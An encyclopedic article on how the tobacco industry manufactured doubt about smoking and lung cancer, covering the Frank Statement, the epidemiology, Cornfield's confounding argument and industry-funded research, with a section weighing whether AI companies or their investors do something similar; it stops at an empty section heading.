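# Tobacco industry manufactured doubt and its possible parallels in the AI industry

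## The tobacco strategy and the question it raises about AI

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a joint response to research linking smoking with lung cancer. For more than forty years afterwards, their companies demanded ever stronger proof of the link, paid for their own research and publicised scientists who doubted it. This combination, called the tobacco strategy, kept the harm in apparent dispute long after scientists had settled the matter. Critics have since accused other industries, including oil and soft drinks, of borrowing from it, and some now accuse companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) of doing the same. There are several conflicting versions of this accusation, and judging any of them requires a fairly exact understanding of what the cigarette companies did.

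### The Plaza Hotel meeting and the Frank Statement

Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, organised the meeting. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to 14 December, while PBS's *A Council of War* dates it to the 15th. Both may be right, since according to Trinity College's *Fake News* the executives first met among themselves and saw their public relations advisers the next day. Every major company except Liggett took part. According to PBS, they came because they feared that two studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer could destroy the industry.

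The advisers were Hill and Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the United States, with clients in steel, oil and aircraft. The historian Allan Brandt recounts in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that the firm's founder, John Hill, had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s. Hill's staff thought it short-sighted to attack the researchers personally or simply to assure the public that cigarettes were safe. They were also wary of advertising, because everyone knew that advertisers were self-interested, whereas scientists had a reputation for disinterestedness. So the firm set out to gain control of the scientific question itself, and began by looking for researchers who were sceptical of the link, distrusted statistical methods or had another hypothesis about the cause of cancer.

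The companies also agreed not to claim in their marketing that a special filter or a better choice of tobacco made their own brand "less likely to cause you-know-what", in the words of a planning memo from the public relations firm. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the memo in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009). The companies presumably saw that anyone advertising a safer cigarette would be conceding that the others were dangerous.

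The first public result was an advertisement, despite the firm's doubts about the medium. On 4 January 1954 the companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. *TIRC Announced*, a later note in the archive of industry documents, puts its reach at more than 400 newspapers and an estimated 43 million Americans, figures that come from papers filed in a 1995 lawsuit. Nine manufacturers and five associations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners signed it. Liggett was missing from the signatories too.

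The signatories made three specific promises, which Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces in full. They would help pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" and set up a joint body for this purpose, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They would also put a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" in charge of its research, with an advisory board of scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business. The signatories made broader promises too, calling people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and pledging to cooperate closely with those who protect public health.

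The signatories implied more than this. They opened with "experiments with mice", which they said specialists did not regard as conclusive. They mentioned studies of human patients only later, as "statistics purporting to link" smoking with lung cancer. They then cited "distinguished authorities" as saying that research indicated many possible causes of the disease, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, that there was no proof that smoking was one of the causes, and that the statistics could apply "with equal force" to many other features of modern life.

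These points establish very little. Smoking can be a cause of lung cancer even if the disease has many other possible causes, and experts can agree that it is *a* cause while disagreeing about *the* cause. The claim about proof depends on what counts as proof, and the signatories did not name any result that would satisfy them. On safety, they offered only a belief: "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." A smoker who read the page quickly would still have concluded that the question was open, that responsible people were looking into it, and that there was no reason to stop smoking in the meantime. The judges called this the industry's "open question" position, and the companies held to it for more than forty years.

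### From 1953 to the 2006 ruling

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1953 | Cigarette executives meet at the Plaza Hotel and hire Hill and Knowlton. |
| 4 January 1954 | The companies publish the Frank Statement and announce their research committee. |
| By 1958 | A second joint body, the Tobacco Institute, is issuing press releases for the industry. |
| 11 January 1964 | The US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, publishes a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. |
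| 1 May 1972 | Fred Panzer, a publicist at the Tobacco Institute, describes the strategy in an internal memo. |
| 1994 | Company executives tell a congressional committee that nobody has proved that smoking causes cancer. |
| 1998 | The largest companies reach a settlement with 46 states. |
| 1999 | The federal government sues the companies under a law against racketeering. |
| September 2004 | The trial opens; it lasts nine months. |
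| 17 August 2006 | A federal judge finds that the companies conspired to deceive the public about smoking. |

In 1964, after fourteen months of work, Terry's committee of ten concluded that the effect of cigarettes on lung cancer in men "far outweighs all other factors", as the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* records. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the trial judge, Kessler (2006), treated this report as the point at which scientists reached a consensus. Kessler found that the evidence was growing between 1953 and 1964, but that no consensus yet existed. The campaign therefore began about ten years before the consensus and continued for some thirty-five years after it. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) notes that companies still described the health hazards as unproven in 1999.

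Liggett eventually joined the others but later broke with them. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and it helped the government's lawyers. Kessler counted this as withdrawal from the conspiracy and imposed no injunction on the company. In 2009 the appeals court upheld most of the ruling.

### Four tests for manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty about a harm that an interested party creates or prolongs on purpose, beyond what the evidence supports. Plenty of doubt is nothing of the kind, so the term needs conditions. The tobacco case suggests four, and the accusation holds in full only where a company or industry meets all of them:

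1. The evidence of harm was already strong.
2. The companies privately accepted it.
3. They publicly denied it.
4. They organised to spread the denial.

Strong evidence is a lower standard than consensus. If the standard were consensus, the first ten years of the tobacco campaign, including the Frank Statement, would not count as manufactured doubt. The companies made a similar argument about secondhand smoke. They said that scientists had reached no consensus on it until 1986, so the companies' earlier statements were opinions held in good faith. The D.C. Circuit found this argument irrelevant because Kessler had relied on what the companies knew as well as on the state of the science. The companies' own research had pointed to the hazard since the 1970s.

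Private acceptance is the hardest of the four to establish, because a company has no mind of its own. The appeals judges doubted that a court may find an intention to deceive by combining what different employees knew. Some particular person has to have known the truth, or at least been reckless about it. But the judges allowed a court to infer this from a pattern. For example, a company's research shows that its product is addictive, employees acknowledge this in internal memos, and the chief executive or another senior officer then tells the public the opposite. A court may conclude that the officer meant to deceive, even without proof that the officer saw those particular memos.

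Even for tobacco, it is uncertain when the industry first met this condition. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who represented the industry, recalled that in 1953 many of its officials thought the claims about lung cancer were unsubstantiated and expected them to collapse. Some of the men at the Plaza may have believed what they signed. If so, it was their successors who manufactured doubt in the full sense, by repeating the same position while evidence accumulated in their own files.

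Denial has to include casting doubt on a harm as well as flatly rejecting it. In the 1972 memo, which SourceWatch quotes, Panzer described the industry's approach over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". An executive who calls a harm "unproven" has not quite said that the product is safe, and can defend the statement as literally true, but it has much the same effect on a listener. Under American law, a half-truth told in order to mislead can also count as fraud.

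The tobacco strategy was organised, unlike a lie told by a single executive in an interview. The cigarette companies had a shared message and joint bodies to spread it. Company executives sat on the boards of these bodies, which trained company representatives in what to say and paid for research to support the message.

Honest scientific doubt does not meet the test of private acceptance. A statistician who questioned the cancer studies in 1953, and who would have changed position given better data, was doing ordinary scientific work. The appeals judges made the same distinction when they wrote that they were not dealing with "accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade". But Hill's staff sought out sincere sceptics because they were sincere, and a company can manufacture doubt by choosing which honest doubters to fund and quote. The four tests therefore apply to the party that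 organises the publicity, and a scientist's sincerity does not clear the company that paid for it.

A company can spend heavily on ordinary lobbying against regulation, and win, without manufacturing doubt. If it tells legislators that a rule would cost too much or hand the market to foreign rivals, it is arguing about policy and need not deny any fact about harm. Panzer's memo also has an example of this, the industry's defence of the public's right to smoke. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine in American constitutional law protects attempts to persuade the government, even self-serving ones. Kessler therefore left six of the alleged acts, all of them testimony to Congress, out of the case. The appeals judges did not decide whether that was correct, but they held that the doctrine does not protect statements the speaker knows to be false.

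### The same question about AI

The same small group of companies made cigarettes, held the damaging research and paid the publicists. In AI, different parties can fill these roles. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general models. Other technology firms sell them chips and computing power, or build products on their models. Investors, including venture capital funds, own shares in both. Political groups include trade associations, think tanks and super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. All of these parties may stand to lose from strict regulation, but they do not all have the same information. A frontier AI company sees a model's test results before releasing it, while an investor who calls the dangers imaginary may never have seen such results.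 One party would then hold the private knowledge and another would issue the public denial, so neither alone would meet all four tests.

A risk finding is a test result, incident, study or internal report indicating that an AI system causes or could cause harm. Examples include an evaluation in which a model gives usable help with a cyberattack, a case in which a chatbot encouraged a user's self-harm, an academic study of how a system affects its users, and a memo in which a company's own engineers warn about a product. These findings differ considerably in weight, because a documented injury is evidence that a harm has happened, while a laboratory test usually shows only that it could. The cigarette companies' main dispute was about whether one product caused one disease, whereas "AI risk" covers everything from bad medical advice to the loss of human control over very capable systems. The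 evidence can be strong for some of these harms and weak for others, so the four tests have to be applied to each harm separately.

People who compare AI with tobacco disagree about who resembles the cigarette companies. One view is that people who ask for more evidence before governments regulate AI are repeating the tobacco industry's demand for proof. A second is that company money distorts research on AI, much as tobacco money distorted research on smoking, and that this can happen even if nobody lies. A third is that AI companies do the reverse of what cigarette companies did, exaggerating the danger of their products to make them look powerful or to bring about rules that suit the largest firms. A fourth is that investors and political groups are sowing doubt, while some AI companies themselves warn of the risks.

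Not all of this can be true of the same company and the same harm. A company can't exaggerate and conceal the same danger at once, although it could exaggerate a distant catastrophe while playing down an injury its product is causing now. Much of the disagreement is about the first two tests: how strong the evidence on AI risk is, and whether the companies know more than they tell. For smoking, few people still dispute the answer to either. Epidemiologists answered the first by showing that the statistical link between smoking and disease was causal.

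## How smoking was shown to cause lung cancer, and what the companies demanded as proof

Doctors in England and Wales recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947, a fifteenfold rise that population growth could not explain. Better diagnosis accounted for some of the rise. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill doubted that it accounted for all of it, because recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best hospitals. Doll was a physician and Hill a statistician, both at the Medical Research Council's statistical unit in London. They considered two main possible causes, polluted air and tobacco. Exposure to both had grown over the same decades, so the trend alone could not show which was responsible, if either was.

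### The hospital studies of 1950

In a case-control study, investigators find people who have a disease (the cases) and similar people who do not (the controls), and ask both groups about their past. Doll and Hill arranged for twenty London hospitals to notify them, starting in April 1948, of patients with cancer of the lung, stomach or bowel. Four hospital social workers questioned the patients using a set form. For each lung cancer patient, they also interviewed a patient, usually in the same hospital, who was of the same sex and age group and had a disease other than cancer. By October 1949 they had 709 pairs, 649 of men and 60 of women.

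Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a similar American study in the same year, with 605 male cases. Doll and Hill reported its main results beside their own:

| Group | Lung cancer patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| London men who had never smoked regularly | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| London women who had never smoked regularly | 31.7% | 53.3% |
| London male smokers on 25 or more cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |
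| American men who smoked less than one cigarette a day | 1.3% | 14.6% |
| American men who smoked more than 20 a day | 51.2% | 19.1% |

Nearly every man in London smoked, so the gap in the first row looks small. There were 2 non-smokers among the 649 cases and 27 among the 649 controls. The odds of being a smoker were about fourteen times higher among the cases (647 to 2) than among the controls (622 to 27). *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that for a rare disease the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is how many times more often the disease occurs in exposed people than in unexposed people. The estimate of fourteen is fragile, because one more non-smoker among the cases would have lowered it to about nine.

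Data on the amount smoked gave firmer evidence. Doll and Hill estimated that people who smoked 3 cigarettes a day had 6 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, rising to 26 times at 20 a day and 65 times at 60. They called these estimates speculative because they had to assume that the controls smoked as much as Londoners in general.

Doll and Hill also checked for interviewer bias. The interviewers nearly always knew who had cancer and where, and might have pressed the lung patients harder about cigarettes. But 209 patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, these patients would also have been recorded as heavy smokers, but their recorded habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer. About 62% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the smokers among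 the controls, although inhaling would be expected to increase the risk. Doll and Hill published this result without explaining it.

A case-control study depends on patients' memories and on a fair choice of controls. It does not measure anyone's chance of falling ill, because the investigators decide how many sick and healthy people to include. It also cannot distinguish a cause of the disease from something that merely occurs alongside it. Doll and Hill recognised that the same association would appear if lung cancer made people smoke, or if smoking and cancer had a common cause. They rejected the first possibility because the patients had taken up smoking long before they had symptoms. Against the second, they wrote only that they could not "envisage any common cause" that would lead to the habit and then to the disease 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking was an important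 factor in producing lung cancer. The conclusion was reasonable, but their dismissal of a common cause relied on what two investigators could imagine, and critics attacked that step.

### Following smokers forward

A cohort study runs in the other direction: investigators record who smokes, then count the deaths. In October 1951 Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire to 59,600 British doctors, and about 41,000 returned usable answers. After 29 months they had counted 789 deaths, 35 of them from lung cancer, and the link between lung cancer and the amount smoked was already statistically significant. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) gave later figures for the same doctors. The yearly death rate from lung cancer per 100,000 was 7 among non-smokers, 57 among those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 139 among those who smoked 15 to 24, and 227 among those who smoked 25 or more, which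 is 32 times the rate among non-smokers.

In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 men for 44 months and published their results in 1958. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) puts the relative risk of lung cancer for smokers in their data at 10.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.02 to 14.36. Chance is very unlikely to explain the result in a study this large.

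In cohort studies, people describe their smoking before anyone knows who will fall ill, so illness can't distort their memory of it. These studies also measure death rates directly and show what happens to people who stop smoking. Leroy Burney, then Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, reviewed the evidence in a medical journal and reported that quitting lowered the risk, most of all for people who had quit at least ten years earlier (Burney, 1959). But the doctors had chosen for themselves whether to smoke, and people who choose to smoke may differ from others in ways that affect their risk of lung cancer.

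Only an experiment deals with that problem directly, and the experiments were on animals. Wynder and Graham had produced skin cancers in mice by painting tar from cigarette smoke on their backs. This was the kind of work the companies dismissed in the Frank Statement as "experiments with mice". Because the experimenter decides which mice get the tar, a hidden difference between the animals is an unlikely explanation. The weakness is that mouse skin differs from human lung tissue. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) reports that researchers who applied smoke or tar to the lungs and airways of animals failed to produce lung tumours, except possibly in dogs. Studies of human tissue provided some of the missing evidence. Pathologists compared lung tissue from 402 men without knowing who had smoked, and found abnormal changes in the smokers.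 This showed damage in the tissue that smoke reaches, although the men had still chosen for themselves whether to smoke.

### The objections of Fisher and Berkson

Ronald Fisher had built much of modern statistics and was also a leading geneticist, so few people were better qualified to question whether smoking caused lung cancer. He accepted that smokers had more lung cancer, but offered two other explanations in letters to medical and scientific journals, which *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) reprinted. An early, unnoticed stage of the disease might irritate the lungs and incline people to smoke. Or some people's genes might make them more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. Such a gene would be a confounder, a hidden factor that could produce both the exposure and the disease, and so a misleading link between them.

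Fisher looked for evidence in twins. Identical twins share all their genes, so if they resemble each other in smoking more than other twins do, genes probably influence the habit. Among German men, 24% of identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51% of non-identical pairs. A critic replied that identical twins might copy each other. Fisher then produced figures from a London hospital on female twins. Of 27 identical pairs separated at birth or soon after, 23 had similar smoking habits, as did 21 of the 26 identical pairs who had grown up together. These figures are decent evidence that genes affect smoking, but no evidence that the same genes cause lung cancer. Fisher also did not estimate how strongly those genes would have to affect cancer risk to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

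Fisher thought the case against smoking was no stronger for showing that risk was higher among heavier smokers and lower among people who had stopped. He argued, and this is logically valid, that both patterns would follow if a gene affected lung cancer risk as well as how much and how long people smoked. He conceded that a gene could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common within a few decades, but he argued that smoking could not explain it either, because lung cancer was rising faster in men while most of the recent growth in smoking was among women. Doll and Hill had in effect answered this in 1950, when they pointed out that the disease takes decades to appear and that most women old enough to be at risk had never smoked or had only recently started.

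Fisher put most weight on the anomaly about inhaling. He calculated that if inhaling made no difference among men who smoked similar amounts, about 445 inhalers in the London data should have had cancer, but only 399 did. He wrote that anyone who inferred from the same data that cigarettes caused cancer should also believe that inhaling protected against it. This was a fair criticism of one set of data. But Doll and Hill had already found no such difference when they compared the lung cancer patients with all their other patients, and four later studies of men found more inhaling among those with cancer.

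Joseph Berkson, a biostatistician at the Mayo Clinic, raised a different objection, about how people came to be in the studies. If smokers with lung cancer were more likely to enter hospital than non-smokers with the disease, hospital studies would show a link even if none existed in the general population. Robert Korteweg, a Dutch researcher, examined similar selection problems in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations* (1956). These problems can also affect cohort studies. Suppose smoking were harmless, and 90 in every 100,000 people, smokers and non-smokers alike, were about to die of lung cancer. If all the sick smokers joined the study but only 10 of every 90 sick non-smokers did, the investigators would find a ninefold risk among smokers solely because of who had joined.

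If this bias explained the link between smoking and lung cancer, the link should have weakened over time, because people who were well when they joined could not have stayed away on account of a cancer they did not yet have. Among the British doctors it did not weaken. The rates Burney quoted, from Doll and Hill's second report on the doctors, put the heaviest smokers' risk at about 24 times that of non-smokers, and later figures put it at 32 times. It would also be odd for selection to bias hospital studies and cohort studies in the same direction, because they recruit people in such different ways.

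Both men had links with the industry, though neither link is easy to date. On 8 July 1957 a minister told the House of Commons that Fisher was a scientific consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, a British industry body (Hansard, 1957). Fisher's first published letter on the subject had appeared two days earlier, so he was already a consultant when the controversy began, or very nearly. The biographical note in his pamphlet lists his medals and professorships but not this post. According to SourceWatch's *Joseph Berkson*, a short and rather thin entry, Berkson received a grant from the Council for Tobacco Research. The entry gives no date, but the American companies' research committee took that name only in 1964, which suggests that the money came after the objections that made Berkson useful to the industry. These links don't make either man's arguments wrong, and the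 arguments still had to be answered on their merits.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

The statistician Jerome Cornfield supplied one in 1959, with five colleagues, among them Haenszel, Hammond and Wynder. They asked how powerful Fisher's gene would have to be, rather than whether it existed. *Smoking and lung cancer* reviewed all the evidence, but this argument has lasted longest. An epidemiology journal reprinted the paper in 2009.

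Assume that smoking has no effect on lung cancer, and that some hidden factor multiplies a person's risk by r. A share p1 of smokers carry the factor, and a smaller share p0 of non-smokers. If a person without the factor has a risk of b, a carrier has a risk of rb. The average risk among smokers is then:

p1 × rb + (1 − p1) × b = b(1 + p1(r − 1))

Among non-smokers it is b(1 + p0(r − 1)), by the same reasoning. Dividing one by the other removes b and leaves the relative risk that an investigator would observe:

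RR = (1 + p1(r − 1)) / (1 + p0(r − 1))

RR can never exceed p1/p0. Multiplying the top of the fraction for RR by p0 gives p0 + p0p1(r − 1), and multiplying the bottom by p1 gives p1 + p0p1(r − 1). Since p0 is smaller than p1, the first result is smaller than the second, so RR must be less than p1/p0. RR gets closer to this limit as r increases. RR also cannot exceed r, because it is largest when every smoker and no non-smoker carries the factor, and it then equals r.

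For a relative risk of 9, the factor must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and must itself raise the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold. If 10% of non-smokers carry it, more than 90% of smokers must, because exactly 90% would be enough only if r were infinite. The table shows how quickly these requirements become impossible to meet.

| Non-smokers who carry the factor | Smokers who must carry it, at the least | Increase in risk it must cause if every smoker carries it |
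|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | about 10-fold |
| 5% | 45% | about 16-fold |
| 10% | 90% | 81-fold |
| 12% | More than 100%, which is impossible | No increase is enough |

The factor could explain the heaviest smokers' relative risk of 32 only if no more than about 3% of non-smokers carried it. Fisher's twin data had shown some inherited tendency to smoke, but nothing close to a gene that almost separates smokers from non-smokers and also multiplies cancer risk many times over. Cornfield's group concluded that "no such agent has been found or suggested" (quoted in *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis*, 2021).

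Later statisticians have made the test harder to pass. Cornfield's condition considers the factor's links to smoking and to cancer separately, while *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* combines them. Even if both links had a strength of 10.73, the factor could account for only a 5.63-fold excess in Hammond and Horn's data, and smoking would still have to raise the risk at least 1.91-fold. A related measure, the E-value, is the smallest strength that both links would need to explain away an association completely. Its formula is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), so a relative risk (RR) of 9 gives an E-value of about 17.5. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) traces the measure to Cornfield's inequality.

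The argument does not rule out a weaker confounder that inflated the figures somewhat. It also works only because the relative risk of lung cancer was so large. Hill pointed out that smokers died of coronary thrombosis no more than twice as often as non-smokers. A factor only twice as common among smokers could explain that difference, and diet or lack of exercise might well be such a factor. Hill thought there was good evidence that smoking contributed to heart disease too, but this argument could not establish it.

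### The 1964 report and Hill's nine considerations

By the time Cornfield's paper appeared, several official bodies had accepted the link. A study group with members from the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two national research institutes concluded in 1957 that the evidence was "beyond a reasonable doubt". Two years later, Burney called smoking the principal cause of the increase in lung cancer. The report that Surgeon General Luther Terry published in January 1964 carried more weight, largely because of how he had chosen the committee that wrote it.

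Terry's staff listed about 150 scientists who had taken no public position on smoking. Medical associations, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobby, could each strike out any name without giving a reason. None of the ten members chosen for the committee had led any of the main studies. The committee did listen to both sides, and the acknowledgements in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health* (1964) thank Doll, Cornfield and Hammond as well as Berkson, the president of the Tobacco Institute and the six major cigarette companies. Members and staff went through some 7,000 studies, according to *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024). LeMaistre, a member of the committee, wrote most of that history, and Shopland, who had worked on the committee's staff, completed it after LeMaistre's death.

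The committee judged each disease by five criteria: whether different studies agreed, how strong the association was, how specific it was to that disease, whether smoking came first, and whether the evidence as a whole made sense. For lung cancer it had 29 case-control studies and 7 cohort studies, all of which found an association. It accepted that smoking caused cancer of the lung and larynx in men, but declined to say so for cancer of the oesophagus and bladder, although every case-control study of those cancers had also found an association. Parascandola and colleagues found that the committee applied its criteria unevenly and in practice relied most on strength and coherence. They found no causal verdict, in this report or its 1982 successor, on any cancer with a pooled odds ratio below 3. The ten members were evidently not willing to blame cigarettes for every disease associated with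 smoking, which made their verdict on lung cancer harder to dismiss.

A year later Hill addressed the same problem in a lecture to specialists in occupational medicine. He named nine features of an association to consider before calling it causal.

| Consideration | Its bearing on smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Strength | Smokers die of it nine to ten times as often as non-smokers. |
| Consistency | Studies of different designs, in different places, agree. |
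| Specificity | Smokers die more often of other diseases too, but the excess is far smaller. |
| Temporality | Patients started smoking decades before they fell ill. |
| Biological gradient | The death rate rises steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked. |
| Plausibility | Hill thought nobody could insist on this, since it depends on the biology of the day. |
| Coherence | The rise over time, the difference between the sexes and the damaged tissue all fit. |
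| Experiment | People who stop smoking lower their risk. |
| Analogy | Hill's example was drugs in pregnancy: after thalidomide, slighter evidence should suffice. |

Textbooks often present these as a checklist, which *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticises as a misreading. Hill said that none of the nine was indispensable and none could settle whether a link was causal. They were meant to help judge whether any other explanation fits the facts equally well or better, and by 1965 nobody had one for the link between smoking and lung cancer.

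The last part of the lecture, on when to act, has had less attention. Hill thought scientists should judge evidence without regard to its consequences, but people deciding whether to act would need more or less evidence depending on how much harm a mistake would do. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little harm would follow if the drug turned out to be safe. Fair evidence might be enough to replace an oil that probably caused cancer in a workshop. But Hill wanted "very strong evidence" before anyone made people stop smoking cigarettes they enjoyed. A tobacco company could have cited that in its own defense, but Hill added that very strong evidence did not mean answering every critic first. All scientific work is incomplete, he wrote, and this gives nobody "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have".

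### "Not proven"

The companies' public answer hardly changed as this evidence came in. Liggett, which had stayed away from the Plaza Hotel meeting, quoted Berkson in its 1957 annual report as saying that the evidence did not establish the link "on any reasonable scientific basis". In 1960 Clarence Cook Little, scientific director of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, lectured to a local cancer association in Rochester, New York. In the lecture, *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* (Little, 1960), he spoke of "the complex problem of lung cancer" and all its possible causes, and mentioned the $3.5 million in research grants that he and his advisory board had awarded. Cornfield's paper had come out a year earlier, but Little still called the link a "theory" in his title.

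Dismissing the human studies as statistics amounts to asking for an experiment on people. Fisher openly argued that any association observed without an experiment leaves other explanations possible. For smoking, the decisive experiment would have meant choosing at random which of thousands of young people would smoke, and keeping both groups to their assignment for several decades. No doctor could ethically have run it. A company that accepted nothing less could therefore never lose the argument, however much other evidence accumulated. The nearest substitute came from people who gave up smoking, and their risk of lung cancer fell.

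Companies could also ask for a mechanism. In 1950 nobody knew which substance in smoke caused cancer. Doll and Hill mentioned arsenic, possibly from insecticides sprayed on the crop, but had no evidence of their own. Identifying the substance was a proper scientific question and might have led to a safer cigarette, but it wasn't necessary for knowing that cigarettes killed people. Hill's best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales, where 16 men died of lung cancer in ten years when about one such death was expected. No one had identified the agent by the time of his lecture, but he doubted that anybody would hesitate to call the refinery a grave hazard.

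Most smokers never got lung cancer, and the companies could ask how cigarettes could then be the cause. Smoking greatly increased a risk that was very small to begin with. Among the British doctors who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, lung cancer killed only about one in 440 each year, so even after a 32-fold increase in risk, most did not die of it. Similarly, few people who carry the meningococcus bacterium develop meningitis, as Hill noted, but the bacterium still causes the disease.

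The difficulty is more serious in court, where the question is what killed one particular person. If the relative risk is 9, roughly eight in nine lung cancers among smokers would not have occurred without smoking, but statistics cannot identify which ones. Doll was still giving evidence on the subject at 91, in *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco Ltd* (2005), a suit that a smoker's widow brought in the Scottish Court of Session and lost.

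An honest sceptic might have raised any of these points, and some did. But Fisher said what would change his mind. He wrote that if geneticists had shown that smokers and non-smokers did not differ in their genes, one could confidently infer causation of one kind or the other. The companies named no such finding in the Frank Statement. They also applied the standard for a finished science to a smoker's much smaller decision about whether to quit, which did not require certainty. A fair chance that cigarettes multiplied the risk of a usually fatal disease by nine was reason enough to consider quitting. Hill set his very high bar for making people stop smoking, whereas a warning leaves the choice to them.

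S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, came to much the same view. Green later wrote that insisting on scientific proof always leads to delay, and that guilty parties usually respond this way first. Green thought such proof had never been the proper basis for political or legal action, which should depend on what was reasonable in the circumstances.

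## How tobacco companies used paid research to sustain doubt

A company that calls a harm "unproven" is more believable if it is funding research into that harm. The cigarette companies promised such research in the Frank Statement and paid for it for more than forty years. Most of the scientists who took the money seem to have done honest work, and some of it was excellent, so fraud explains little of how this research kept the dispute going. Who chose the projects and who decided which results the public would hear about mattered more.

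### The research committee and its scientific board

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, gave grants to outside scientists. A Scientific Advisory Board of respected researchers reviewed the applications. The committee said it assured grantees "complete scientific freedom". SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research* calls this assurance partly true but generally misleading, because a funder that picks only friendly scientists has no need to interfere.

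K. Michael Cummings, of the Roswell Park Cancer Institute in Buffalo, polled scientists whom the council had funded. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported that 93% of them strongly believed that smoking caused most deaths from lung cancer. The council was then spending $18 million a year, and the industry responded to the poll by saying that it sponsored studies without regard to results. This may well have been true of the grants that the board approved. The companies gained whatever the results were, because funding research into smoking and health implied that the question was still open.

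The industry's scientific advisory board helped sustain doubt in the same way. Warner (1991), in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, pointed out that its members chose grants independently but had never publicly opposed the industry's position. By sitting on the board and saying nothing, even a member who was privately certain that cigarettes killed people could help the companies suggest otherwise.

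Much of the money went to research that had little to do with smoking. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* records that the council boasted of supporting the immunology research for which Baruj Benacerraf won a Nobel Prize. That research was valuable, but it could not help a smoker decide whether to stop. A similar pattern appears in much more recent research. Braun and colleagues counted 3,186 articles with tobacco industry funding between 2008 and early 2022. Chemistry was the largest subject, while public health made up less than 2% of the subject labels. However, China's state tobacco company paid for 37% of these articles, so they are weak evidence about the American companies' intentions.

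The sugar industry had used a similar method before the cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel. Robert Hockett, who became the tobacco committee's associate scientific director in 1954, had been scientific director of the Sugar Research Foundation. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) quotes the foundation's annual report for 1950, in which the foundation acknowledged evidence that sugar was implicated in tooth decay and said its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". The sugar companies also had a separate public relations body, much as the cigarette companies later had the Tobacco Institute alongside their research committee. Hockett's move and the similar structure don't prove that the cigarette companies copied the sugar industry's plan, and Hill and Knowlton had its own ideas.

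### Projects that lawyers chose

The advisory board did not control all of the council's money. Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* recounts that, from 1966, industry lawyers made many of the funding decisions directly. Between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to what it called special projects. Lawyers helped select and design these projects and spread their results. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003), in its proposed findings to the court before the racketeering trial, said that lawyers recommended projects and the companies accepted their recommendations.

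Ernest Pepples, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, explained the purpose of the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) to the company's chairman in 1978: "Originally, CTR was organized as a public relations effort." He said the research had since also met a legal responsibility and could supply quick replies to anti-smoking groups, while the special projects served "to find scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses". Lawyers probably took over the special projects because a board of scientists has no particular skill in finding witnesses. Lawyers could also try to keep the research secret, because American courts protect many communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure to the other side in a lawsuit.

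Law firms themselves paid for some research on genetic factors in lung disease and on how stress and low-protein diets affect health. Each of these factors was a reasonable subject for a scientist to study, and each could be the kind of confounder Fisher had proposed. The firms wanted this research because a defendant could use it to suggest that something other than cigarettes had made a plaintiff ill.

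The total of $14.6 million is a minimum. It comes from *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), which relied on documents from an anonymous source, Congress and the papers of a former officer of British American Tobacco. Many of these documents were Brown & Williamson's files, and other companies may have held records of further payments.

### The Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research

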